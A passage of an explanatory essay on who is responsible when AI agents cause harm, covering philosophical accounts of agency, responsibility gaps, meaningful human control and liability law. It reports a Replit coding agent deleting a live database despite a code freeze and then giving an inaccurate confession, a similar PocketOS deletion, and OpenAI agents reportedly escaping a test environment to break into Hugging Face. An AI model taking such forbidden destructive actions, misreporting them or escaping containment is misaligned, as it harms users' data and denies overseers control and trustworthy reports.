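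The example about promises is a better test. A model can compare two of its statements within a conversation and revise one, so it is too strong to say that models cannot reconcile them. But the revision usually has no effect on the model's next conversation, and a promise that lapses when a new conversation starts is a weak commitment. An agent that kept lasting notes and acted on them would come closer to making a real one.

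Keshet's claim about intrinsic meaning draws on John Searle, who argued in 1980 that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that Searle's view is no longer popular, and that most theorists would grant AI systems the same kind of representations as people. They use an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Roughly, an internal state represents something if the two are correlated and the system uses that correlation to perform a function it acquired through evolution or learning from feedback. A coding agent that learned from test results to keep track of which files exist would seem to have such representations.

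Keshet also requires that the state mean something *to the system*. The paper illustrates this requirement with the dog and the thermometer but gives no test for it, so nobody can check this half of the premise in a new kind of system. Readers who think Shea's account is complete will reject the requirement, and those who agree with Searle will accept it whatever the experiments find.

### The case for responsibility

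Porter (2024) defends the opposite view in *Moral Agency in Silico*. Following Dennett, Porter defines free will as a system's ability to weigh options, act consistently with its values, and change its mind when it gets new information or finds an inconsistency. Free will in this sense doesn't require consciousness and comes in degrees.

To test this, Porter gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic a dilemma about a self-driving car, with sampling set to remove randomness. The car could kill two pedestrians or go off a cliff and kill its passenger. All four models chose to sacrifice the passenger. When Porter said that the passenger was the model's mother, all four chose to sacrifice the pedestrians. Porter then raised the number of pedestrians until the models switched back, which took between 3 and 20 pedestrians. With friends pleading, it took between 5 and 500. When asked to review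 their decisions, all four models identified inconsistencies, three disagreed with some of their choices, and two proposed changes to their moral framework.

The models evidently respond to changes in a story in a fairly orderly way, but a model that had only learned how people tend to answer such questions would also respond to them. Language models also don't have mothers, so any question about their mother was hypothetical. Two of the models gave outcomes values below −100, the intended minimum. Porter reports that the models experienced discomfort at their inconsistencies, but the instructions had asked them to reflect on any discomfort they experienced. The models' choices had no effect, so the experiment tested receptivity but barely tested reactivity. Porter rates language models "medium" for moral agency, above dogs and below people, but this is a judgement, not a score from the experiment.

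Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets aside what a system is and defines when it is responsible for an outcome. The definition has a causal condition and an epistemic one:

- The action caused the outcome. Roughly, it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that guaranteed the outcome, and some alternative action would not have produced the outcome by the same route.
- The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Failing that, it is enough if the agent believed that some alternative would have left the outcome exactly as likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

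In one of the paper's examples, two assassins each control one of a bomb's two switches. One detonator works if only switch 1 is on, another if only switch 2 is on, and a third whenever switch 1 is on. The second assassin turns on switch 2, thinking there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on switch 1. The first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

The causal condition holds because the bomb would not have exploded if he had left switch 2 off. For the epistemic condition, the chances of an explosion as he saw them were:

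P(explosion | switch 2 on) = 1

P(explosion | switch 2 off) = 0.6

He knowingly raised the chance of an explosion, so he is responsible. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which in this case is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The example shows why the definition puts the chance of the outcome first. Turning on switch 2 would cause the explosion only if switch 1 stayed off (a chance of 0.4). Leaving switch 2 off would count as a cause if switch 1 was on (a chance of 0.6), because a different detonator would then work. An assassin who cared only about not being a cause would therefore turn on switch 2 and guarantee the explosion. The chance of being a cause matters only when the chance of the outcome is the same either way. This tie-breaker explains why a member of a firing squad is responsible even if he believes that the others will certainly kill the prisoner.

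Engineers could build this definition into a system that predicts the results of its actions. But Beckers assumes that the control condition is met whenever a program runs correctly, which Keshet disputes. Beckers also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, and as coming before any judgement of blame or praise. A system could therefore be responsible in Beckers's sense but not in Keshet's, so part of their disagreement is about what "responsible" means.

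An agent that never considered a risk is also not responsible under the definition, because the definition uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose a coding agent thinks a deletion has a 5% chance of destroying live data, and that asking the user first has no such risk. If it deletes without asking and the data are lost, it is responsible, but it would not be if it had carelessly put the chance at zero.

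### Is a sense of agency necessary?

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no barrier in principle to an AI system meeting most of the requirements for responsibility. Such a system could represent the consequences of its actions, the alternatives, and whether an action counts as right or wrong. It is doubtful whether it could also meet the requirement of being aware of the action as *its own*.

In one thought experiment, Marta has COVID-19 without realising it and sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that she is that Marta, she knows what Marta is doing but not what she herself is doing, and she isn't responsible for it. An AI agent could be in a similar position. If ten copies of a model work on the same servers and the log records that agent 7 has deleted a table, agent 7 could know everything in the log without knowing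 that it deleted the table itself. Giving the agent a label doesn't solve this, because the agent still has to know that the label refers to itself.

Philosophers disagree about what this first-person knowledge requires. Some explain it by conscious experience, in which case nobody can say whether an AI system could have it. In earlier work, Sebastián explained it by its role in how a living thing tries to maintain itself. On that view, present models probably lack it because people maintain them. Others deny that first-person knowledge is a special kind of knowledge. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that if that is right, the reluctance to hold AI systems responsible may have no good basis.

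Responsibility seems to depend much more on knowing that one is doing something than on *feeling* that one is doing it. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested people acting under orders. Women took turns as agent and victim. The agent could press a key to earn five pence and either take the same amount from the victim or give her a painful electric shock. Sometimes the agent chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do. A tone followed each keypress, and the agent estimated the delay between the two.

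Agents judged the delay to be 437 milliseconds on average under orders and 370 milliseconds when they chose freely. A longer estimate means weaker intentional binding. The free choices always came before the orders, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the difference. In a second experiment, with 20 women, agents rated their responsibility at 35% under orders and 87% when they chose. Under orders, their brains also responded less strongly to the tone.

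Caspar and colleagues say that a reduced sense of agency does not justify the defence of "only obeying orders", since society can still expect people to resist. In a later experiment, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018, *Only giving orders?*) had one volunteer order another to give the shocks, and found that the sense of agency fell in both those who gave orders and those who received them. This makes it even harder to base responsibility on the sense of agency, because a chain of command would then make everyone in it less responsible.

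Negligence suggests that people can be responsible for harm without feeling that they caused it. A man who forgets a pan on the stove and burns down a block of flats never felt himself start a fire, yet people blame him because he could and should have remembered. The feeling isn't sufficient for responsibility either, since students have thought they stopped a cursor on a toy when they hadn't.

These cases show that a person can be responsible for an act without feeling that she did it. They don't show that a being that had never felt itself do anything could be responsible, because the man with the pan usually knows what he is doing. For AI systems, the functional counterpart of the feeling matters mainly because it supports control. An agent that can't tell the changes it made from those other people made will have trouble noticing that it has done harm, and more trouble repairing it.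 It would also be hard to call negligent, because negligence presupposes that the agent could have taken more care.

### Which entity would be responsible?

When a person does something wrong, it is usually clear whom to blame. With a language model, there are at least three candidates.

| Candidate | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | They store what training taught the model, and they persist between conversations | They do nothing until someone runs them, and thousands of unrelated conversations use them at once |
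| The character, such as the Assistant | It has the apparent values and habits that people would praise or blame | The same weights can produce other characters, and it is unclear whether it exists apart from what the model writes |
| The single conversation | It contains the reasons, the decision and the act | It may last only minutes, and it had no part in forming the values it acts on |

Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that an AI system should need some unity of purpose to count as an agent. The weights do badly by this standard, because they may be helping one user break into a network and another defend it. A single conversation does better, because it usually has one task. It also fits Fischer and Ravizza's account best, since the process that responds to reasons is the model running on a particular text. For an agent with tools, that process would include its instructions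 and any notes it keeps. The character might be a better candidate for responsibility if, as Keshet thinks, responsibility requires commitments, because only the character seems to hold the same values across conversations.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller note that a person can be to blame for an act even if she ceases to exist immediately afterwards, so the fact that an AI system will be gone within the hour does not by itself rule out holding it responsible. Survival does matter for punishment, because whoever is punished has to be the one who did it. Farina (2022) argues that if being aware of oneself as the agent of an action involves awareness of a self, nobody can settle whether AI systems could be responsible without first working out what a self is.

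### What blame and punishment could achieve

Some philosophers justify blame and punishment by their results. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that the responsible party is whoever must be punished or rewarded to produce the intended effect. Language models might meet this standard fairly easily, because criticism often changes what a model does in the rest of a conversation, and training with rewards changes what it does afterwards.

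Retraining can correct a model's behavior, but it also works on a spam filter, which nobody considers responsible for losing an email. Punishment is supposed to give the wrongdoer a reason to behave differently, whereas retraining changes a model whether or not it understands why. If the conversation is to blame rather than the weights, retraining also changes the wrong thing, because that conversation is over and the new weights will affect every later one. A warning in an agent's instructions is closer to a deterrent, since the agent can take it into account before acting. For the warning to work as a threat, the agent would need something to lose, and it isn't clear what that would be.

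On the more common view, blame is a response to what a wrongdoer deserves for a past act. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay shaped much of the later debate, connected it with resentment and indignation at the ill will or indifference that people show one another. An AI agent that deletes a company's records has shown ill will or indifference only if it has some attitude towards the people who depend on those records, and a fluent apology is poor evidence that it does. Strawson thought that people see those who are exempt from blame as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Developers already treat models this way, and can limit an agent's permissions, retrain it or withdraw it without first deciding whether it deserves blame.

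## Which people are responsible when nobody chose the output

Whether or not an AI agent deserves blame, somebody may have to answer to the people it has harmed. With ordinary products, it is usually clear who. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) contrasts this example with machines that can learn. It argues that some of the harm such machines do falls into a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should answer for the harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible.

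### The argument for a gap

Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The manual for an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator answers for what the machine does as described, and the manufacturer answers for anything else.
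3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Learning by trial and error makes some errors unavoidable, so an error need not be a fault in the design.
5. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has more information than a supervisor would.
6. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

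In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

Matthias thinks that society can't do without such machines and must find a new way to deal with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, draws the opposite conclusion about weapons. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, since this is the least respect an army owes its enemies. There are three candidates:

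- The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target. Nor are they if the weapon has learned to make choices that they could not predict, just as parents don't answer for their grown-up children.
- The commanding officer answers for artillery shells that land off target, having accepted that risk by giving the order to fire. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, its orders do not determine what it does, and it would be unfair to blame the officer.
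- The machine can't be responsible unless it makes sense to punish it, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Neither argument fits today's language-model agents very well. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so they can't say that the model rewrote its own rules afterwards. They still can't test every text an agent might read, so its behaviour remains partly unpredictable. But Sparrow accepts that if a weapon were autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, it might be similar enough to artillery that the officer would be responsible. People still set the final goals of today's agents, even though the agents choose many of the means. By Sparrow's reasoning, the people who put such an agent to work are probably still responsible for what it does.

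### Can people answer for what they could not predict?

In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the reply that manufacturers can predict errors statistically. Knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular elevator will, so Matthias thinks such a statistic doesn't help settle who is responsible. This dismissal seems hasty, because people are often responsible for risks they can only estimate, as the artillery officer is.

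Suppose a company's coding agent wrongly deletes live data once in every million tasks, and that customers give it 50 million tasks a year. These figures are invented:

Expected deletions per year = 50,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 50

The company can be almost certain that some customers will lose their data, though it can't know which ones. A customer who gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year has about a 0.1% chance of losing data that year and may never have seen the agent fail. Nobody chose any of the 50 deletions, but the company chose to release a product that would cause about that many, and it was in the best position to know the rate.

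*"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025) describes the philosopher Peter Königs as taking a similar view of self-driving cars. Königs says that an engineer can be responsible for harm even if the car acted autonomously and unpredictably, and that engineers should do more to foresee and limit the risk. On this view, a responsibility gap can plausibly arise only if the harm is not due to carelessness or malice, and even then it is of little concern.

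Champagne objects that nobody can accept that a responsibility gap exists and be indifferent to it, just as nobody can call something a calamity and deny that it is bad. At most, this shows that a gap is bad to some degree, not that it is worse than going without the machine. Champagne also argues that engineers can't foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot does. But such a robot's decisions would have no causal link to its makers, and Champagne says that nobody has built one yet. The PocketOS agent could delete the database only because it had an access key with broad permissions, which somebody could have restricted.

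In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If the harm can be traced to people, they are responsible. If it can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame. Either way, there is no gap. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly argue that such harms are either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

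The dilemma is convincing if responsibility means blame, since victims sometimes look for a culprit when there isn't one. But a business owner whose records have vanished may also reasonably want to know why it happened and who will stop it from happening again, even if nobody did anything wrong. Oimann and Tollon observe in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of the dispute repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially about how much attitudes such as resentment matter to it.

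### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has concentrated too much on blame, and distinguish four kinds of gap:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Nobody involved could have predicted or prevented a self-driving car's crash |
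| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her reasons and actions to others | A doctor can't explain to a patient a diagnosis that she made with AI |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A government agency relies on a private company's AI system for its decisions |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | Managers think only about the technical benefits of a product |

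Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. A company can compensate a customer for lost data without explaining the loss, and it can explain the loss without ensuring that anyone will prevent another. Unlike the other gaps, a gap in active responsibility exists before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit people and that it isn't her job to minimise any harm from them.

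Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Bureaucracies and corporations have long had the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein argued in 2025 that language models make this problem worse in organisations. Secrecy adds to the problem too. Some US states allocated welfare benefits with software from private contractors, who were unable or unwilling to explain its mistakes.

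Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise replies that compare AI failures to bridge collapses. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept AI systems on the same terms, provided failures were as rare as technically feasible and the risk to each person was as low as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that it is still unclear what reasonable care means for AI. Bridge engineers have long-established standards, but makers of coding agents are still working out which precautions a customer can expect.

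### Designing systems so that someone can answer for them

Instead of looking for someone to blame after an accident, designers can try to prevent gaps from arising. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out one way to do this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, by treating the machine as part of the process by which people act. This gives two conditions:

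- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

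A system can give the right results without meeting the tracking condition. In one well-known example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a coding agent might leave a database alone because its name includes the word "production", not because customers need the data. Someone who tested it only on production databases with that word in their names would think it was safe.

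The tracing condition explains why it isn't enough to have a person approve each action. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on doesn't understand what she is approving. The condition can also fail when the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility are split between people. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person has both, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say there is arguably a responsibility gap.

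Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control in this sense, and is to blame because of that control. The conditions can also be hard to apply. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) points out that reasons don't always favour a single course of action. Suppose an agent can fix a faulty website either by taking it offline for an hour or by risking the loss of a few orders. If the owner's reasons don't favour one over the other, it is unclear what tracking them would require.

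The agent could ask the owner, but only if the owner is available and has time to answer. Sparrow argues that armies will be under pressure to remove human approval from weapons, because battles are becoming too fast for it. Software companies face similar but milder pressure, since an agent that keeps stopping for permission saves its users less work. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a person could have prevented it only if the software had waited for approval.

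### The database deleted on Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his account, he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

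At least three parties had some part in this: the developer that trained the model, Replit as the deployer, and Lemkin as the user. The public accounts suggest the following answers about each:

| Party | What it could foresee | What it could prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Models sometimes disobey instructions, though it could not know when this one would | It could train the model to be more careful with destructive commands, but it did not control access to the database |
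| Replit | An agent that can change live data can destroy it | It could keep the agent away from live data, or have ordinary software enforce a freeze |
| Lemkin | The agent might disobey again, since he had already complained of unauthorised changes and invented data | He could stop using the agent or keep a separate copy of the data, but he could not enforce the freeze |

Replit bears the most responsibility on this analysis, because it could foresee this kind of accident and was best placed to prevent it. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Within days, Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The speed of the response suggests that this precaution had been feasible before the accident. A risk can look more obvious after an accident, so the quick response doesn't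 prove that Replit was careless, but keeping test data apart from live data was already a familiar practice in software engineering.

The system failed the tracking condition of meaningful human control because it did not track Lemkin's reason for the freeze. His instruction was only text in the model's input, and the software would not block a command that violated it. It is harder to tell whether the tracing condition was met. Replit's engineers presumably knew how the agent was connected to the data, and Lemkin knew that he wanted nothing changed. The public accounts do not make clear whether any one person both understood the danger and accepted responsibility for preventing it.

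Afterwards, the agent wrote a confession saying that it had panicked, ignored Lemkin's instructions and destroyed months of work. It also wrote that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. He had been working with the agent for less than two weeks, so "months of work" was doubtful too.

Like the PocketOS agent's reply, the confession is weak evidence of what went on inside the model, and is useful mainly as a source of claims to check. Logs can show which command ran and whether the text the model received included the instruction to freeze, but they can't confirm that the agent panicked or that the rule influenced it when it issued the command. The confession could also mislead people about responsibility, because "I" refers to the agent, the one party that can't pay compensation or redesign the product.

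Nine months later, another agent deleted PocketOS's database. The accident at Replit had been widely reported, so the companies involved could no longer say that nobody had foreseen one like it. This time the cloud provider Railway was also involved, which gave more companies a chance to prevent the loss but made it easier for each to blame another.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's 2019 article draws on past accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Many people blamed the plant's operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open.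 But the light they relied on showed only that the system had sent the valve a command to close, not that the valve had closed.

Case studies such as Elish's show how this pattern arises, but not how common it is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more recent example. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while an operator sat inside to supervise it. Prosecutors charged the operator, who could have intervened. But Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed such tests to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that Uber and the authorities also bear some of the blame and owe the public an explanation.

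This does not excuse the operator, whose job was to watch the road. A fair judgement would depend on whether the company trained her properly and whether a person can realistically stay alert while a car drives itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against both blaming an operator who had no fair chance to prevent the harm and blaming nobody for harm that people could have avoided.

The Replit case is a partial exception to Elish's pattern. Lemkin was the person closest to the agent, but Replit's chief executive apologised to him. Lemkin was a paying customer with a large audience, and he told the story himself. An employee assigned to supervise the same agent might have found it much harder to direct attention to the company that made it.

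### Do people feel less in control when they act with a machine?

*Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026), a review, reports that people tend to feel less agency when they see an AI system as having more, even if their actual control stays the same. People also tend to shift blame to such systems. If so, operators may not feel responsible for harm they could have prevented.

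In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) tested how people feel when they share a movement with a computer. They recruited 46 students in pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor, and used it to press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and the student estimated the delay. Each student did this alone, with a computer, and with their partner. At the end, the students rated from −3 to +3 how much they agreed that they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally.

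When two students shared a cursor, it moved to the average of their positions. With the computer, the cursor was also an average, but the computer kept adjusting its own position to bring the cursor to a button it had picked at random. For example, if the computer wanted the cursor at 10 and the student's hand was at 6, it would set its own position to 14:

Cursor = (6 + 14) / 2 = 10

If the student moved to 8, the computer would move to 12, and the cursor would still be at 10. The position of the student's hand was part of the calculation but had almost no effect on the result.

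| Who moved the cursor | Average agency rating | Estimate of 300 ms | Estimate of 500 ms | Estimate of 700 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student alone | 2.57 | 314 ms | 489 ms | 682 ms |
| Student and computer | −2.24 | 341 ms | 491 ms | 632 ms |
| Two students | 0.24 | 387 ms | 507 ms | 661 ms |

Students felt far less agency with the computer, and they were right, because it had taken most of their control. The experiment therefore can't show that people feel less agency merely because their partner is a machine. A computer that adapted to the students' movements might have produced different ratings.

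The students' estimates of the delay averaged 495 milliseconds when they worked alone, 488 with the computer and 518 with another student, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. This analysis left out five students who could not reliably tell the short delays from the long ones. If intentional binding reflected the feeling of agency, the delays should have seemed longest with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the results of their movements. An earlier experiment with similar shared control found stronger binding with a human partner than with a computer, so the evidence is mixed.

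The average rating for two students combines those who felt that they had pressed the button intentionally with those who did not. Compared with their own estimates when acting alone, students who felt agency gave shorter estimates than those who did not. In most pairs, one partner consistently moved first, and these leaders tended to report more agency than the followers. People can evidently lose the feeling of control when another person takes the lead, too.

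These results bear on whether it is fair to blame someone who supervises an agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that people who rely on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results, and may then fail the tracing condition even if their job description makes them responsible. But the feeling alone doesn't show whether they had control. A supervisor who could have stopped a deletion may still be to blame, even if she felt like a bystander. If her approval made no more difference than the students' hands did with the computer, she is in a moral crumple zone, however much in charge she felt.

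## How the law assigns liability for what AI systems do

A court can order a company to pay for harm without deciding that anyone deserves blame for it. This kind of liability is a duty to compensate, so it has to fall on someone who can pay. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that nobody can sue, fine or jail an AI agent. The victim therefore needs legal grounds for a claim against a person or a company.

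Control matters in negligence, product liability and employers' liability, though in different ways. In negligence, the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The claim depends on what the defendant could have foreseen and prevented. In product liability, the victim has to prove that a product was defective. The manufacturer may then have to pay however careful it was, though its liability can depend on whether the defect arose while it still controlled the product. Employers also pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. To decide whether a worker counts as an employee, courts have traditionally looked at whether the company had the right to direct how the worker did the job, so a shop isn't usually liable for the mistakes of a plumber it calls in.

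The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs fits AI agents badly, because software can't commit a wrong in the legal sense. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The firm thinks this works against companies, since they can't argue that their own tool was acting outside its job. But it also helps them, because a customer whose files are deleted by software generally has to show that the company was careless or that the product was defective. If a human assistant had carelessly deleted the files, her employer would be liable even if it had done nothing wrong.

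### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistakes concerns a flight that Jake Moffatt booked with Air Canada in November 2022, after his grandmother died. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, the chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that he could apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares as he understood it, and Air Canada replied that he had not followed the proper procedure.

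The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, identified this passage as one of the two key ones. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's description of the argument, which the airline may never have put so strongly.

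In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he had lost money by relying on a false answer. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. It awarded him $650.88 in damages, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

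The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and this one is less relevant to AI agents than its fame suggests, because the chatbot only gave information. Moffatt won because he had relied on what it told him, but a stranger whose database an agent deletes has not relied on anything. The tribunal's refusal to let a company treat its own software as a separate party does carry over to agents.

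American rulings since then have mostly decided which claims may go ahead, not who has to pay. Dickinson Wright mentions *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. The "agent" is Workday, not its software, so the court did not have to decide whether a program can be an agent in law.

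### The defence that California removed

Defendants in California can no longer make Air Canada's argument. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore covers a model's developer, a company that fine-tunes the model and a business that merely runs it.

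The section leaves every other defence in place, and specifically allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. Suppose a hospital's AI system misdiagnoses a patient, an example also used in an analysis for the California Legislature. The hospital can't defend itself by saying that the system reached the diagnosis independently, but it can argue that the patient would have suffered the same harm anyway, that no hospital could have expected the error, or that the developer hid a known fault.

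AB 316 also creates no new duty, so the patient still has to prove that the hospital was careless or prove some other claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. It stops a defendant from arguing that the machine caused the harm on its own, but "nobody could have predicted this" is still a good answer to a negligence claim, so much of the philosophers' case for a responsibility gap survives.

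A lawsuit against OpenAI may show how much effect the new section has. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in San Francisco under California's computer crime law and cited the new section. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

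The criminal law covers anyone who "knowingly" gains or causes access without permission. Barring OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously does not prove that it knew what they were doing, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The section that removes this defence also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The nonprofit that is suing is not the company the agents hacked, so the court may have to decide whether the section applies.

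California's own lawsuit, filed in November 2026, instead focuses on foreseeability, which AB 316 leaves open. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If many of those occasions came before July, the company will find it hard to argue that it could not have expected another. The state wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. As of mid-November, no court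 had ruled on its claims.

### Software as a product in the European Union

European law puts less weight on what a company could foresee. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive counts software as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, its preamble says a developer of AI systems should count as a manufacturer.

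A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented and labelled the product and how it interacts with other products. The directive adds the product's ability to keep learning after sale to this list. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This applies even if, as Matthias argued, a machine's learning takes control away from its manufacturer.

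A manufacturer's liability also depends on its control over the product after sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on the market. It now loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs a model on its own servers and can change it at any time will find it difficult to argue that it no longer controls the product. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability, and this could include a business that downloads an open model and retrains it.

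Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states have some freedom to restrict this defence. A company can't rely on its own ignorance if others could have discovered the defect. After the accidents at Replit and PocketOS, this defence would be hard to use for a coding agent that deletes data.

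Victims also get help with proof, because a customer can't easily find out what went wrong inside a model:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to prove the opposite.

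These advantages go only to individuals, and the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. A European company in PocketOS's position would get nothing under the directive, because the victim would be a business and the data commercial.

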